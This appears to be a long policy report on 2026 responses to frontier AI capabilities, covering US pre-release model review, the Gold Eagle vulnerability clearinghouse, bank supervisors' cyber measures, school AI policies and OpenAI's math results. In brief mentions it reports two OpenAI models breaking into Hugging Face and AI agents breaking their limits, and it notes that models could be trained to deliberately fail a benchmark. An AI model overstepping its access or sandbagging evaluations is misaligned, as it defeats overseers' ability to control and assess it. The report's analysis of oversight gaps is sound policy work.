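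Some critics objected mainly to how officials made the decision. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that appointees were choosing, company by company, who got a new model, with no law or oversight. According to a summary by Reporter.gr, a White House official later told CNBC that the government did not approve or reject releases and that all cooperation was voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with what Altman told his staff. OpenAI would also have found a voluntary request difficult to refuse two weeks after the government had forced a rival's models off the market.

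The preview gave about 20 customers a 13-day head start. OpenAI had not named any of them when the preview began, so hospitals and utilities could not tell whether their software suppliers were included.

The government did well on awareness, one of the four signs of preparedness set out at the start. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos in April had alarmed officials, and David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that the company had "spiked the cortisol level" in Washington, though he granted that the warnings had some truth. But the plan was only ten days old when officials first needed it, and they had not worked out the details. They were also short of staff. The order relied partly on the US Tech Force, a federal hiring programme, to find cybersecurity specialists, and the programme had hired only 10 people since December (Washington Technology's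 *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026)). The completed actions the public could see were restrictions on access, which can allow time for repairs but do not replace them.

A few officials could study a new model before release, but most federal employees had to wait for permission to use it. GPT-5.6 became available for government work on 4 August, 26 days after the public could use it, according to Kelley (2026) in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) had warned in March that slow purchasing and a shortage of classified computing were delaying or ending government AI projects.

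### Models that nobody plans to release

The order counts its 30 days back from a planned release, so a model that a company plans to use only internally may never enter the process. *Under the Radar*, the America First Policy Institute's paper from the summer, calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". The order lets developers ask about models "under development", but it leaves open whether or when officials could test them at that stage.

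The June export controls had the same gap. According to a reportedly leaked copy, Lutnick's letter named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but no successors. Some reports suggested that Anthropic finished training a successor in late June. If so, foreign employees barred from the older model could have used the newer one. The institute worries most that such a model could be stolen or misused by insiders. It also points out that the government has no view into Safe Superintelligence, a company that has never released a model.

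A stronger example came in July. The government had reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, but even a thorough review of that model might have missed the danger because the other model was not part of any planned release.

The institute proposes three remedies. The easiest to set up would keep the voluntary process but interpret it more broadly, so that developers gave the government access to any model as soon as it matched or beat their best existing one on the classified benchmark. This would need no new law, but companies could still refuse, and the testers would have much more work. Anthropic alone finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If five developers kept up that pace, the government would receive almost four models a month. CAISI completed roughly two evaluations a month between the first agreements in 2024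 and May 2026.

The second remedy would make access compulsory. It would cover companies that refuse to cooperate or never release anything, and it would let the NSA and the Treasury use the strongest models to search their own systems for flaws. The institute thinks the president could impose this but does not name a law that would allow it. Executive Order 14409 does not authorise compulsory approval of new models. Compulsory access would also put sensitive models, or details about them, in more places. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding such material could attract attackers, and theft is one of the dangers the institute wants to prevent.

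The third option is regular reports, perhaps monthly, on benchmark scores, security weaknesses and how much computing power a company devotes to its internal models. Reports would cost the government little and would not require developers to hand over a model. But officials would depend on the developer's own tests, could hear of a new capability up to a month late, and could not use the model to find flaws.

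All three remedies depend on a hacking benchmark, so they could miss a model that scores slightly below the company's best but has a dangerous new skill the benchmark does not measure. The institute accepts that other dangers, such as biological weapons, will need their own benchmarks.

In August officials took the opposite approach and encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Testing a nearly finished model gives better evidence about what the public will get, because an early version can differ from the finished product, as happened with o3. Testing earlier gives more notice, so a government that wanted both benefits would have to test twice. Only early testing or reporting would cover models that stay inside the company.

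### Governments without access

Allied governments said little in public about how they were preparing. As reported, the order of 12 June applied to friendly foreign governments as well as hostile ones. When The National asked whether the restrictions undermined Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance, the State Department replied that protecting critical technologies was compatible with American dominance in them. When the restrictions were partly lifted on 26 June, selected partners' foreign employees could use the models again, but other countries did not gain a general right of access.

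In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody outside the process knew yet whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

Britain was in the strongest position because its institute deals with developers directly. Microsoft, for example, signed agreements with it and with CAISI at about the same time. CAISI and the British institute also have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and tests. But most of the leading developers are American, and the June controls showed that the US government can cut off access at any time. The European Union relies more on its law, which entitles it to notice and written reports from developers. Officials there can learn about a model without being able to use it to search their own networks.

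China's government depends less on the American process, because Chinese companies make strong models themselves. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that companies take part to stay on good terms with Washington, which Chinese developers do not care about. In July the Chinese company Moonshot presented Kimi K3, which came close to the leading American models on independent benchmarks. The US government has no early access to strong Chinese models, and CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 only after its release.

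Countries with neither a testing institute nor a leading developer must rely on what others publish to prepare. They can still install the patches that software companies produce with early access, which may help a small country more than having the model for a few weeks. CAISI's silence hurts these countries more than Britain, which can run its own tests.

### The framework after August

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary process on time and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). It did not publish the document. According to Axios' September article *Scoop* (2026), the White House showed companies the text at a meeting on 4 August but did not let them scan or photograph it, so they had to work largely from memory.

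People at the meetings described some of the framework's contents. It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During a review, the model stays in a high-security environment where access is restricted and logged in detail. Officials from several agencies take part. Open-weight models are exempt, though the administration was considering adding them, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

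*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calling the secrecy "baffling". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. His distinction seems right, because developers who knew the test questions could train models to pass or deliberately fail, while a hospital needs to know only who can become a trusted partner and whom to ask.

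Developers kept cooperating despite the confusion. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. But in September people involved still did not know whom in government to approach or who would have access to the models. The framework had still not been published on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

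The framework also had no process for publicly reporting incidents that involve unreleased models. CAISI, the NSA and CISA partly filled this gap on 16 October with ten voluntary practices, described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies ask developers to tell CAISI and the NSA about near misses and about significant actions by an AI agent that break its limits. They also recommend telling the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. The practices apply to models that are not meant for release, which the executive order may not cover, but they call for reports only after an incident or near miss.

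In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. This could get test results to decision-makers faster, addressing a weakness seen in June. It also makes it harder for outsiders to trust that politics has not influenced the results, particularly while CAISI cannot publish them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that by December the administration was also setting dates for company safety teams and outside auditors under the separate White House Accord.

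### Gold Eagle

The executive order also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws by 2 July. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, and the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it together, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. AI developers and infrastructure companies can choose to take part. Gold Eagle comes closer to addressing the backlog of unpatched flaws than anything else the government set up in 2026.

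Gold Eagle takes in reports of flaws that AI has found, checks them and removes duplicates. It then passes them to software makers through VINCE, an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University (Mondaq, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*). If three companies scan the same program and find the same flaw, the program's maintainers should get one checked report instead of three unchecked ones. CISA's tool for this was running by mid-August, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026).

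The maintainers still have to write the patch, and Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that, at launch, the administration had not explained which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how the data would be protected. A list of serious unpatched flaws would be very valuable to a thief. Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) cites experts who said that the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

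Funding and legal protection were also uncertain. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The main legal protections for companies that share security information with the government would expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended them. Without them, a company's lawyers might advise against disclosing a flaw.

A public count of flaws received, confirmed and patched, like the one on Anthropic's dashboard, would show whether Gold Eagle speeds up repairs. The Treasury also has its own systems to defend. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026) reports that, after a breach of a Treasury system, leaders of four financial regulators told a House committee on 1 December that they were being "vigilant".

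## What surveys and supervisors show about banks, infrastructure and public agencies

Bank supervisors reacted to Claude Mythos Preview within about a week, and by November most of the British financial firms that regulators surveyed expected models like it to affect them. There is much less evidence that banks now repair their systems faster. Banks should be more able than most institutions to repair their systems quickly, because they have money and specialist staff and supervisors can demand to see their plans, so if banks are slow, hospitals and town councils are probably slower.

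### From the first warnings to written plans

Soon after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Federal Reserve chair Jay Powell and the leaders of the largest Wall Street banks to discuss the weaknesses the model had revealed. The following week, the model dominated the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Most policymakers had expected to discuss the Middle East, private credit and government debt. European Central Bank (ECB) president Christine Lagarde said she did not think there was a governance framework for dealing with such a model.

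Formal instructions to banks took longer.

| Date | Authority | Step | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2026 | British regulators and Treasury | Joint statement on what firms should do | 38 |
| 26 May | ECB | Special meeting with banks | 49 |
| 7 July | ECB | Letter asking banks for action plans | 91 |
| 31 October | ECB | Deadline for the plans | 207 |
| 19 November | British regulators | Draft guidance on cyber resilience | 226 |
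| 26 February 2027 | British regulators | End of consultation on the guidance | 325 |

In May, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms behave, published their *Joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience*. They told firms to make sure their boards understood the risk, fix flaws faster and be ready to recover from attacks. They added that they did not intend to introduce new expectations.

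Claudia Buch (2026), chair of the ECB's supervisory board, wrote to bank chief executives in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*. Each bank had to send ECB supervisors a plan with specific measures, resources, named responsibilities and dates. The plan should cover faster patching, better monitoring and checks on suppliers in the short term, and replacing old systems and improving recovery over a longer period. The ECB would then compare the plans and tell banks what it had learned.

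The ECB was assessing the plans by 9 November, according to its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), so the formal process had taken seven months to get from the announcement of Mythos to written plans. Open-weight developers had probably matched the general ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about two months before the ECB's deadline. Banks could begin repairs before that deadline, and Buch told them to act immediately, but the plans are promises of future work.

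Other supervisors were less prescriptive. On the day of Buch's letter, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey called it "sensible" but said his own approach was "not about issuing edicts" (CNA, *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*). He preferred to bring people together to share what they knew about vulnerabilities. *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reported that US regulators had set no formal expectations by late May. The Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman later said that boards and managers should work actively to prevent cyber incidents but that supervision should fit a bank's size and complexity (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*).

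*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI by October. They asked whether banks used Chinese technology, used AI agents for cyber defence and could control increasingly autonomous systems. Regulators would learn from the answers how a bank uses AI, but a bank that answered all three questions well could still take two months to install an urgent patch.

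A deadline makes someone at each bank responsible for producing a plan and shows the supervisor which banks have not produced one. It may also encourage banks to write whatever will satisfy the supervisor. Bailey's approach may get franker answers, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a bank has acted. The difference between the two approaches has narrowed since July. The British guidance will create no new rules, but regulators plan to give cyber resilience much more weight in supervision, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026).

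### Weaknesses that banks already knew about

Most of the weaknesses supervisors named in 2026 were old. In November 2025, five months before the Mythos announcement, the ECB (2025) told banks to do more to fix weaknesses it had already identified in their cyber resilience and supplier arrangements. It also renewed its focus on long-standing deficiencies in risk reporting and the information systems that support it.

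Buch's letter suggests that some of this work was still unfinished eight months later. She told banks to deal without delay with open findings from inspections, targeted reviews and a 2024 ECB cyber stress test. These findings were much more useful than a general warning about AI, because the banks' own supervisor had examined their systems, told them what was wrong and had the power to press them about it. She does not say how many findings were open or how serious they were, so they are weak evidence of how exposed banks are, but stronger evidence that notice alone may not be enough, even when it is specific and comes from someone with authority.

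Old technology is one reason. When a supplier stops supporting a product, it usually stops writing patches for it, so a bank that learns of a flaw early may still have no patch to install. The bank then has to replace the system or put extra protection around it, which can take far longer than patching. Both the ECB and the British authorities singled out such systems. Buch also asked boards to check whether they had enough money, staff and tools for faster patching. The British authorities warned that firms that had underinvested in basic security would become increasingly exposed.

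The Bank of England has better evidence than most supervisors about how firms perform under attack, because its CBEST programme has specialists imitate real attackers against firms' live systems. ITPro's *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* reports that the Bank's 2025 review of those tests found insufficient detection was a common weakness, which matters because a firm can't use even a good response plan until it notices the intruder.

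The ECB's formal orders to banks are a poorer guide. In 2026 it imposed new measures on 78 banks, and the number of new measures fell by about half from the year before, according to Becker (2026), in *EZB*. Only 12% concerned operational risk, which includes cyberattacks, while a third concerned credit risk. The ECB says it now gives priority to serious weaknesses and had dealt with AI threats in a separate letter, so the fall does not show that banks' security improved. Its priorities for 2027–29 do include resilience to technology risk, according to Teleborsa's *Banche, BCE mantiene stabili i requisiti patrimoniali per il 2027* (2026).

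### How long it takes to install a fix

When a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can work out the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, said this used to take weeks but might now take 30 minutes, according to The Irish Times' *ECB summons banks to urge them to fix flaws* (2026). He wanted banks to install patches much faster than was normal in the market.

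Large companies are far from that speed if Hellekson is right that they take more than 40 days to patch a critical flaw. Elderson's 30 minutes is also only an estimate, and breaking into a bank takes more than working out a flaw. British regulators are more cautious, saying that advanced AI can let attackers exploit flaws within hours or days instead of weeks or months (Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026)). Even if attackers need days, a company that takes 40 days to patch is exposed for most of that time.

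This creates a problem for programmes like Project Glasswing. A software maker's customers usually learn about a flaw when the patch comes out, which is also when attackers can start studying it, so the customers may have no head start. A software maker could help by telling customers a week ahead that an urgent patch is coming, without naming the flaw, so they can have staff ready to test and install it.

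When suppliers release more patches, customers also have more unpatched flaws at any time. The average number of unpatched flaws equals the number that suppliers fix each day multiplied by the days a customer takes to install each fix. At Microsoft's earlier average of 93 fixes a month, a company that used all the affected products and took 40 days to install each fix would have had about 122 known flaws unpatched at any time. At July's rate of 570, the same company would have about 750, and it would have to install each fix in six and a half days to get back to 122. The work would grow more slowly than the number of flaws, because one monthly update fixes many of them.

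British regulators want firms to check continuously, rather than periodically, for weaknesses an attacker could use, starting with systems that face the internet. They also encourage hot patching, which installs fixes automatically without interrupting the service. This matters to banks because their services run around the clock. Phil Skelton of eSentire, a security company that sells help with such problems, told ITPro that patching often takes second place to serving customers.

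Patching quickly is also risky, because a faulty patch can stop payments just as an attacker can. The May statement asked firms to fix flaws faster "while mitigating the operational risks from doing so". The regulators' November practices add that AI tools can give different results when they assess the same system twice, so someone has to check their findings. A bank that wants to install patches in days therefore needs more testing capacity.

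An average patching time can also hide the systems left unpatched. Suppose a bank has 1,000 servers facing the internet and patches 990 of them within a day. Its average will look good, but an attacker could still get in through any one of the other ten. Supervisors would learn more by asking how many exposed systems still had a critical flaw after a day, a week and a month.

### Preparing to be broken into

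By the autumn, supervisors were focusing more on recovery from attacks. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in October that banks could no longer just assume they would keep attackers out. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026) reports that she was working with banks on "bare metal" recovery, in which a bank runs its core services on systems completely separate from its main ones. Under the November draft guidance, firms should be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch without relying on backups that an attacker may have corrupted, according to The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance*.

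Banks need less information from AI developers to recover from an attack than to patch a flaw. To patch, a bank has to know which program is flawed and wait for its maker to write a fix. A bank that can rebuild its payment system within a day has some protection against flaws nobody has found yet and AI models known only to their developers. The preparation is expensive, though, and rebuilding a system does not undo the theft of customers' data.

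Some bankers think they have little time to prepare. A senior executive at a large European bank told Anand and colleagues of worries about major damage to banking and markets within six months. The European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned that the time available to respond had shrunk from days to minutes, according to Central Banking's *ECB tells banks to plan for AI-related collapse in cyber defences*. If the board is right, a committee won't have time to meet during an attack, so banks need to decide in advance who may disconnect a system.

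### What firms told the regulators

In a survey of firms by the Bank of England and the FCA, 88% of respondents expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years, Financial News reports. When asked where frontier AI had most increased management attention, 64% named finding and patching flaws.

These results suggest that awareness, one of the four signs of preparedness, is widespread among the firms that answered. They are much less informative about plans, staff or completed work. The 64% figure compares topics within each firm, so it would include a firm whose managers had ignored patching until April and then discussed it twice. A firm that had patched quickly for years might have had no reason to pay more attention. Neither answer shows how many days a flaw stays open.

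The same two regulators published a broader survey of AI use in October. Of the 196 respondents, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the participating firms and the scope of the questions had changed since 2024, and that most of the detailed findings come from 105 firms that completed the full survey. The results describe those firms and not the whole sector. Four in five had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

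Firms that use AI can't necessarily defend themselves against it. An AI agent that summarises contracts does not install security patches, and each new AI tool gives attackers something else to target. More than 90% of the banks that the ECB supervises use AI, but the ECB still asked all of them for a plan. The survey's finding about suppliers is more useful. Many firms considered their cloud services both highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested their plans for leaving a provider, and a tested plan is much better evidence of readiness than a written one.

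Regulators ran these surveys, so they had no security product to sell. But a firm answering its own regulator has a reason to appear in control, and firms with good systems may be more willing to take part. The ECB warned that its *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) presents banks' own accounts, not a supervisory assessment. The British regulators could check the new answers against CBEST results for the same firms. If firms that reported more attention to patching were no better at stopping or detecting the CBEST testers, the survey would be a poor measure of readiness.

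British firms reported 38 cyber incidents to the FCA in October 2026, the second-highest monthly total in five years and 52% above a peak of about 25 in May 2025. The increase is consistent with the regulators' warnings, but it could also be chance, because the numbers are small and a single flaw at a shared supplier could produce a dozen reports. Firms may also have become better at noticing attacks or quicker to report them, and the total does not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not.

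There have also been confirmed break-ins. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that someone in China had probably used a Chinese AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks, according to Anand and colleagues. However, Garrity of VulnCheck had found no rise in known exploitation in the first half of the year. Supervisors were therefore asking banks to prepare for a threat that had only begun to appear in the records. That is the right time to ask, but having so few recorded cases also makes it easier for banks to delay the work.

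### Large and small firms

The largest firms are probably better prepared, though most of the figures measure their use of AI rather than their preparedness. The ten largest users in the October survey had 43% of all the AI systems reported and 62% of those that firms considered most important. If those shares come from the 105 full responses, the ten averaged about seven times as many systems per firm as the others. Across the British economy, larger firms adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*.

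Large banks are more likely to have their own security teams and to get early access to models. They also have more systems to protect, some of them decades old. A small bank may buy nearly all its software from one company, which can repair it for every customer at once. Such a bank's adaptation time depends mainly on its supplier. The bank can ask how quickly the supplier installs patches and write a time limit into the contract, as Buch advised the larger banks to do.

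Supervisors concentrate on the largest banks. The ECB sent its letter to the 110 banks it supervises directly (Euronews, *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats*, 2026), and Canada's regulator addressed its July warning to the country's largest institutions (The News International, *Canadian regulator warns banks of cyber threats, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos*, 2026). Starting with big banks is sensible because their failure would do the most damage. But one scenario the European Systemic Risk Board described was a gradual loss of confidence in smaller banks. If depositors decide that only the biggest banks are safe from AI, they may move their money before anyone attacks a small one.

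### Banks with and without Mythos

In the spring, JPMorgan Chase, which has a subsidiary that the ECB supervises, had access to Mythos Preview, while Anthropic had refused access to European banks. Elderson called this "unfortunate" and hoped that the American banks would share what they had learned at the meeting on 26 May. Anthropic had agreed to give high-level briefings to the European Commission and the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance officials from the G20 countries. CNA reported that euro-area banks were still excluded from Mythos in early July.

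Elderson told banks that their lack of access was "not an excuse for inaction". Much of what the ECB wanted, such as faster patching and replacing old systems, does not require a frontier model. A bank without access mainly loses the ability to use one to search its own code, which no outside supplier will patch. It could use a weaker public model instead, as many companies did with Claude Opus 4.7.

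Access is not enough either. British regulators warned in November that advanced AI "does not automatically create or enhance effective cyber defence". If a bank already has hundreds of unresolved security findings and too few people to deal with them, a better model will mostly make the list longer, as it did for open-source maintainers.

The ECB could measure how much difference access to Mythos made, because banks with and without it had to submit plans by the same date. It could ask each bank how long it took to fix serious flaws in its own code before and after April, then compare the change in the two groups. Publishing the group totals would give other sectors some of the best evidence available on whether to seek early access, without exposing any bank.

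### Shared infrastructure and public bodies

Even a well-prepared bank relies on systems it does not control. In the October survey, the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the provider relationships firms reported. The European Systemic Risk Board warned that an incident could spread quickly through shared technology providers and software, and described coordinated attacks on the systems that carry and settle payments. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November, in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026), that more capable AI agents and open-weight models were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability.

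A survey of individual banks will mostly miss the risk that many of them would rely on the same alternatives in an outage, and a single bank can do little about it. If a hundred banks each report that they could move their services elsewhere, they may all be planning to use the same two alternatives. Supervisors can look across the whole sector, and the Bank of England will include threats from frontier AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

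The results for banks do not necessarily hold for hospitals, water companies or government offices. Like banks, these institutions run old software and depend on a few suppliers, but a hospital may be unable to switch off a scanner to update it, and a council cannot match a bank's salaries for security staff. Governments have had trouble hiring such staff even for urgent work; the US Tech Force made ten hires in six months. A public body in that position could need several times as long as a bank to act on the same warning, even if both received it at the same time.

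Public bodies could still copy the cheaper parts of the bank supervisors' approach. Buch wrote to a named executive at each bank and set a date for a reply, whereas OpenAI's notice to Services Australia went to a mailbox that staff checked once a day. She also postponed other work she required from the banks so that the same staff could deal with the new threat. A health ministry could do both for its hospitals without access to any unreleased model, but it would still need money to replace systems that no longer receive patches.

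## How schools, universities and mathematicians adapted to visible AI capabilities

Schools have had nearly four years to respond to ChatGPT, and in September 2026 the two largest American school districts were still changing their minds about whether students should use AI. Nobody warned schools before ChatGPT's release, but any teacher has been able to try it since. Schools, universities and mathematicians can therefore show how long adaptation takes once a capability is public.

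### School bans and reversals

Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT on its school networks in December 2022, about two weeks after its release, and New York City did the same in January. Students could still use it on their phones at home. New York lifted its block in May 2023, when schools chancellor David Banks conceded that the district had overlooked the technology's potential. Los Angeles launched its own AI assistant for students, Ed, in March 2024. About three months later, the start-up that had built Ed furloughed most of its staff, and the district switched the assistant off.

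In September 2026 both districts restricted AI again. New York announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). The reversals may be reasonable, since AI in 2026 could do far more of a student's work than the first ChatGPT could. But a teacher in either city has had to follow at least three policies in four years.

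The research organisation RAND has surveyed American schools about their preparations for AI since 2023. The figures below come from three of its reports published in 2025: *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals*, *More Districts Are Training Teachers on Artificial Intelligence* and *AI Use in Schools Is Quickly Increasing but Guidance Lags Behind*.

| When RAND asked | Measure | Share |
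|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Districts that had trained teachers on AI | 23% |
| 2023–24 school year | Principals whose school or district had guidance on AI | 18% |
| Autumn 2024 | Districts that had trained teachers on AI | 48% |
| 2025 | Principals whose school or district had a policy or guidance on AI | 45% |

Both measures rose by at least 25 percentage points, but two years after ChatGPT's release about half of districts still had not trained their teachers. The survey doesn't show how good the training was, and guidance could mean anything from a detailed policy to a short email. By 2025 more than half of students were using AI for school.

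In autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts had given teachers training on AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts. ChatGPT had become available to all of them on the same day, so differences in advance notice can't explain the gap. Differences in money and staff are more likely reasons, although poorer districts may also have had more urgent problems.

Schools also had little evidence to base a policy on. Stanford researchers reviewed 1,686 papers and found only 52 that could test cause and effect, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026). Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. A blanket ban prevents both uses. A rule that allows explanations but forbids finished essays fits the evidence better, but would be much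 harder to enforce.

More research won't settle this quickly, because a trial that follows students for a school year and takes another year to publish will describe a model students have probably stopped using. Schools may have to rely on studies of older models and judge which results still hold, such as whether students learn less when they skip the work.

### How a computer science conference changed its rules

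Theoretical computer scientists acted faster. Each year, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) selects some of the best new papers in the field. Its programme committee concluded that AI had made it much easier to write a paper solving an important problem without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. Someone who wrote a paper this way might not be able to answer basic questions at the conference.

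STOC therefore introduced new rules for its 2027 edition, which has a submission deadline of 2 November 2026. Nobody may be an author on more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and at least one author must explain the work in a 20- to 30-minute video. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. Reviewers may also use it if the authors consent.

The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous editions. In November the conference's public list showed 1,665, or about 17 papers for each of the committee's 99 members, compared with eight for a committee of the same size in earlier years. The rules didn't keep submissions at their old level, but there might have been even more without them. Two other theory conferences had grown by 50% and 66% in a year, and submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning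 conference, had tripled to 60,000.

The video tests an author's understanding more directly than the paper, which AI can write. It must show an author speaking, and STOC lets reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This rule could hurt someone who understands the work but speaks badly on camera. The video could also fail to detect that someone has memorised an explanation, because reviewers can't interrupt a recording to ask questions. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, which would run to at least 555 hours if every author made one.

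STOC could move quickly because a single committee writes the rules for each edition and needs only the steering committee's approval. It also had a fixed deadline and could measure the problem by counting submissions. The committee calls the rules experiments, and the first decisions under them are due on 1 February 2027.

### Hiring when papers are easy to produce

Universities face a harder decision because they often hire people largely based on their papers. One group of theory faculty has urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discusses the proposal in *How Will We Judge?* (2026). The limit would remove most of the advantage of producing dozens of papers with AI, but it would also hide some of the work of a candidate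 who had more than three good ideas.

Mathematicians have proposed changing what counts as an achievement. Thirty-two of them from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) sets out their recommendations. They want the field to put less weight on being first to prove a result, particularly when AI can find the argument with little effort. They recommend that departments give more credit for asking good questions, explaining results clearly and turning an AI's proof into something people can read. They also want departments to value what a mathematician learned from an independent proof, even if AI reached the same result.

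The second idea matters to a doctoral student who has spent two years on a problem and then finds that a company's model has solved it, because the student can still show a department what they learned. The participants also suggested that departments might accept research statements with no future plans, presumably because few applicants can now predict which problems will still be open.

Harvard CMSA encourages departments to adopt what they can immediately and acknowledges that this may mean more work for staff. Reading a candidate's explanations takes longer than counting papers. No department has to follow either proposal, and many had probably advertised jobs for the coming year by late October. A student applying this winter could therefore face one committee that limits recent papers and another that still counts them.

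### What OpenAI knew before mathematicians did

Mathematicians had several public signs during 2026 that OpenAI's internal models were getting better at research.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| 20 February | An internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems |
| May | A disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry |
| August | Ten results on long-standing open problems |
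| 8 September | A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations that describe how fluids move |
| 6 October | Results on 372 open problems |
| 26 October | A proof of the local smoothing conjecture, and results in computer science and physics |

The February problems came from a challenge called First Proof, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) made clear that the model was internal. The May result came from OpenAI's test of a new general-purpose model on a collection of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. Anyone following these announcements could have anticipated the capabilities that followed, but not how quickly they would arrive.

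Many experts had expected much less. According to The Decoder, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said on the company's podcast that at a conference 18 months earlier, 80% of the mathematicians in the room thought larger language models could never solve open research problems. This is one person's recollection of one event, but it fits how surprised people were in the autumn.

OpenAI's staff had better information because they had been testing their models on open problems for more than a year. The breakthroughs came quickly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes watching a single Slack thread where answers appeared, one after another, to questions he and his colleagues had long thought about.

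WAM's *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (2026) reports that the internal model behind the September results started training only on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry $1 million each, and began using the model on the rest. The effort involved about 10,000 AI agents and cost millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes solution a week later.

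The local smoothing proof has the clearest dates. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, holds that waves cannot stay extremely focused for long. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions by 2019. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року*, OpenAI's models produced a proof in every dimension on 18 October and translated it the next day into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI published both versions on 26 October, eight days after the discovery.

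Any of the 372 results released in October that came from the model trained since 28 August had waited at most 39 days for release. Such delays are short for mathematics, where authors can spend months writing up a proof. Access to the model took longer. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* described it as still internal, so outsiders could read its answers but could not ask it their own questions.

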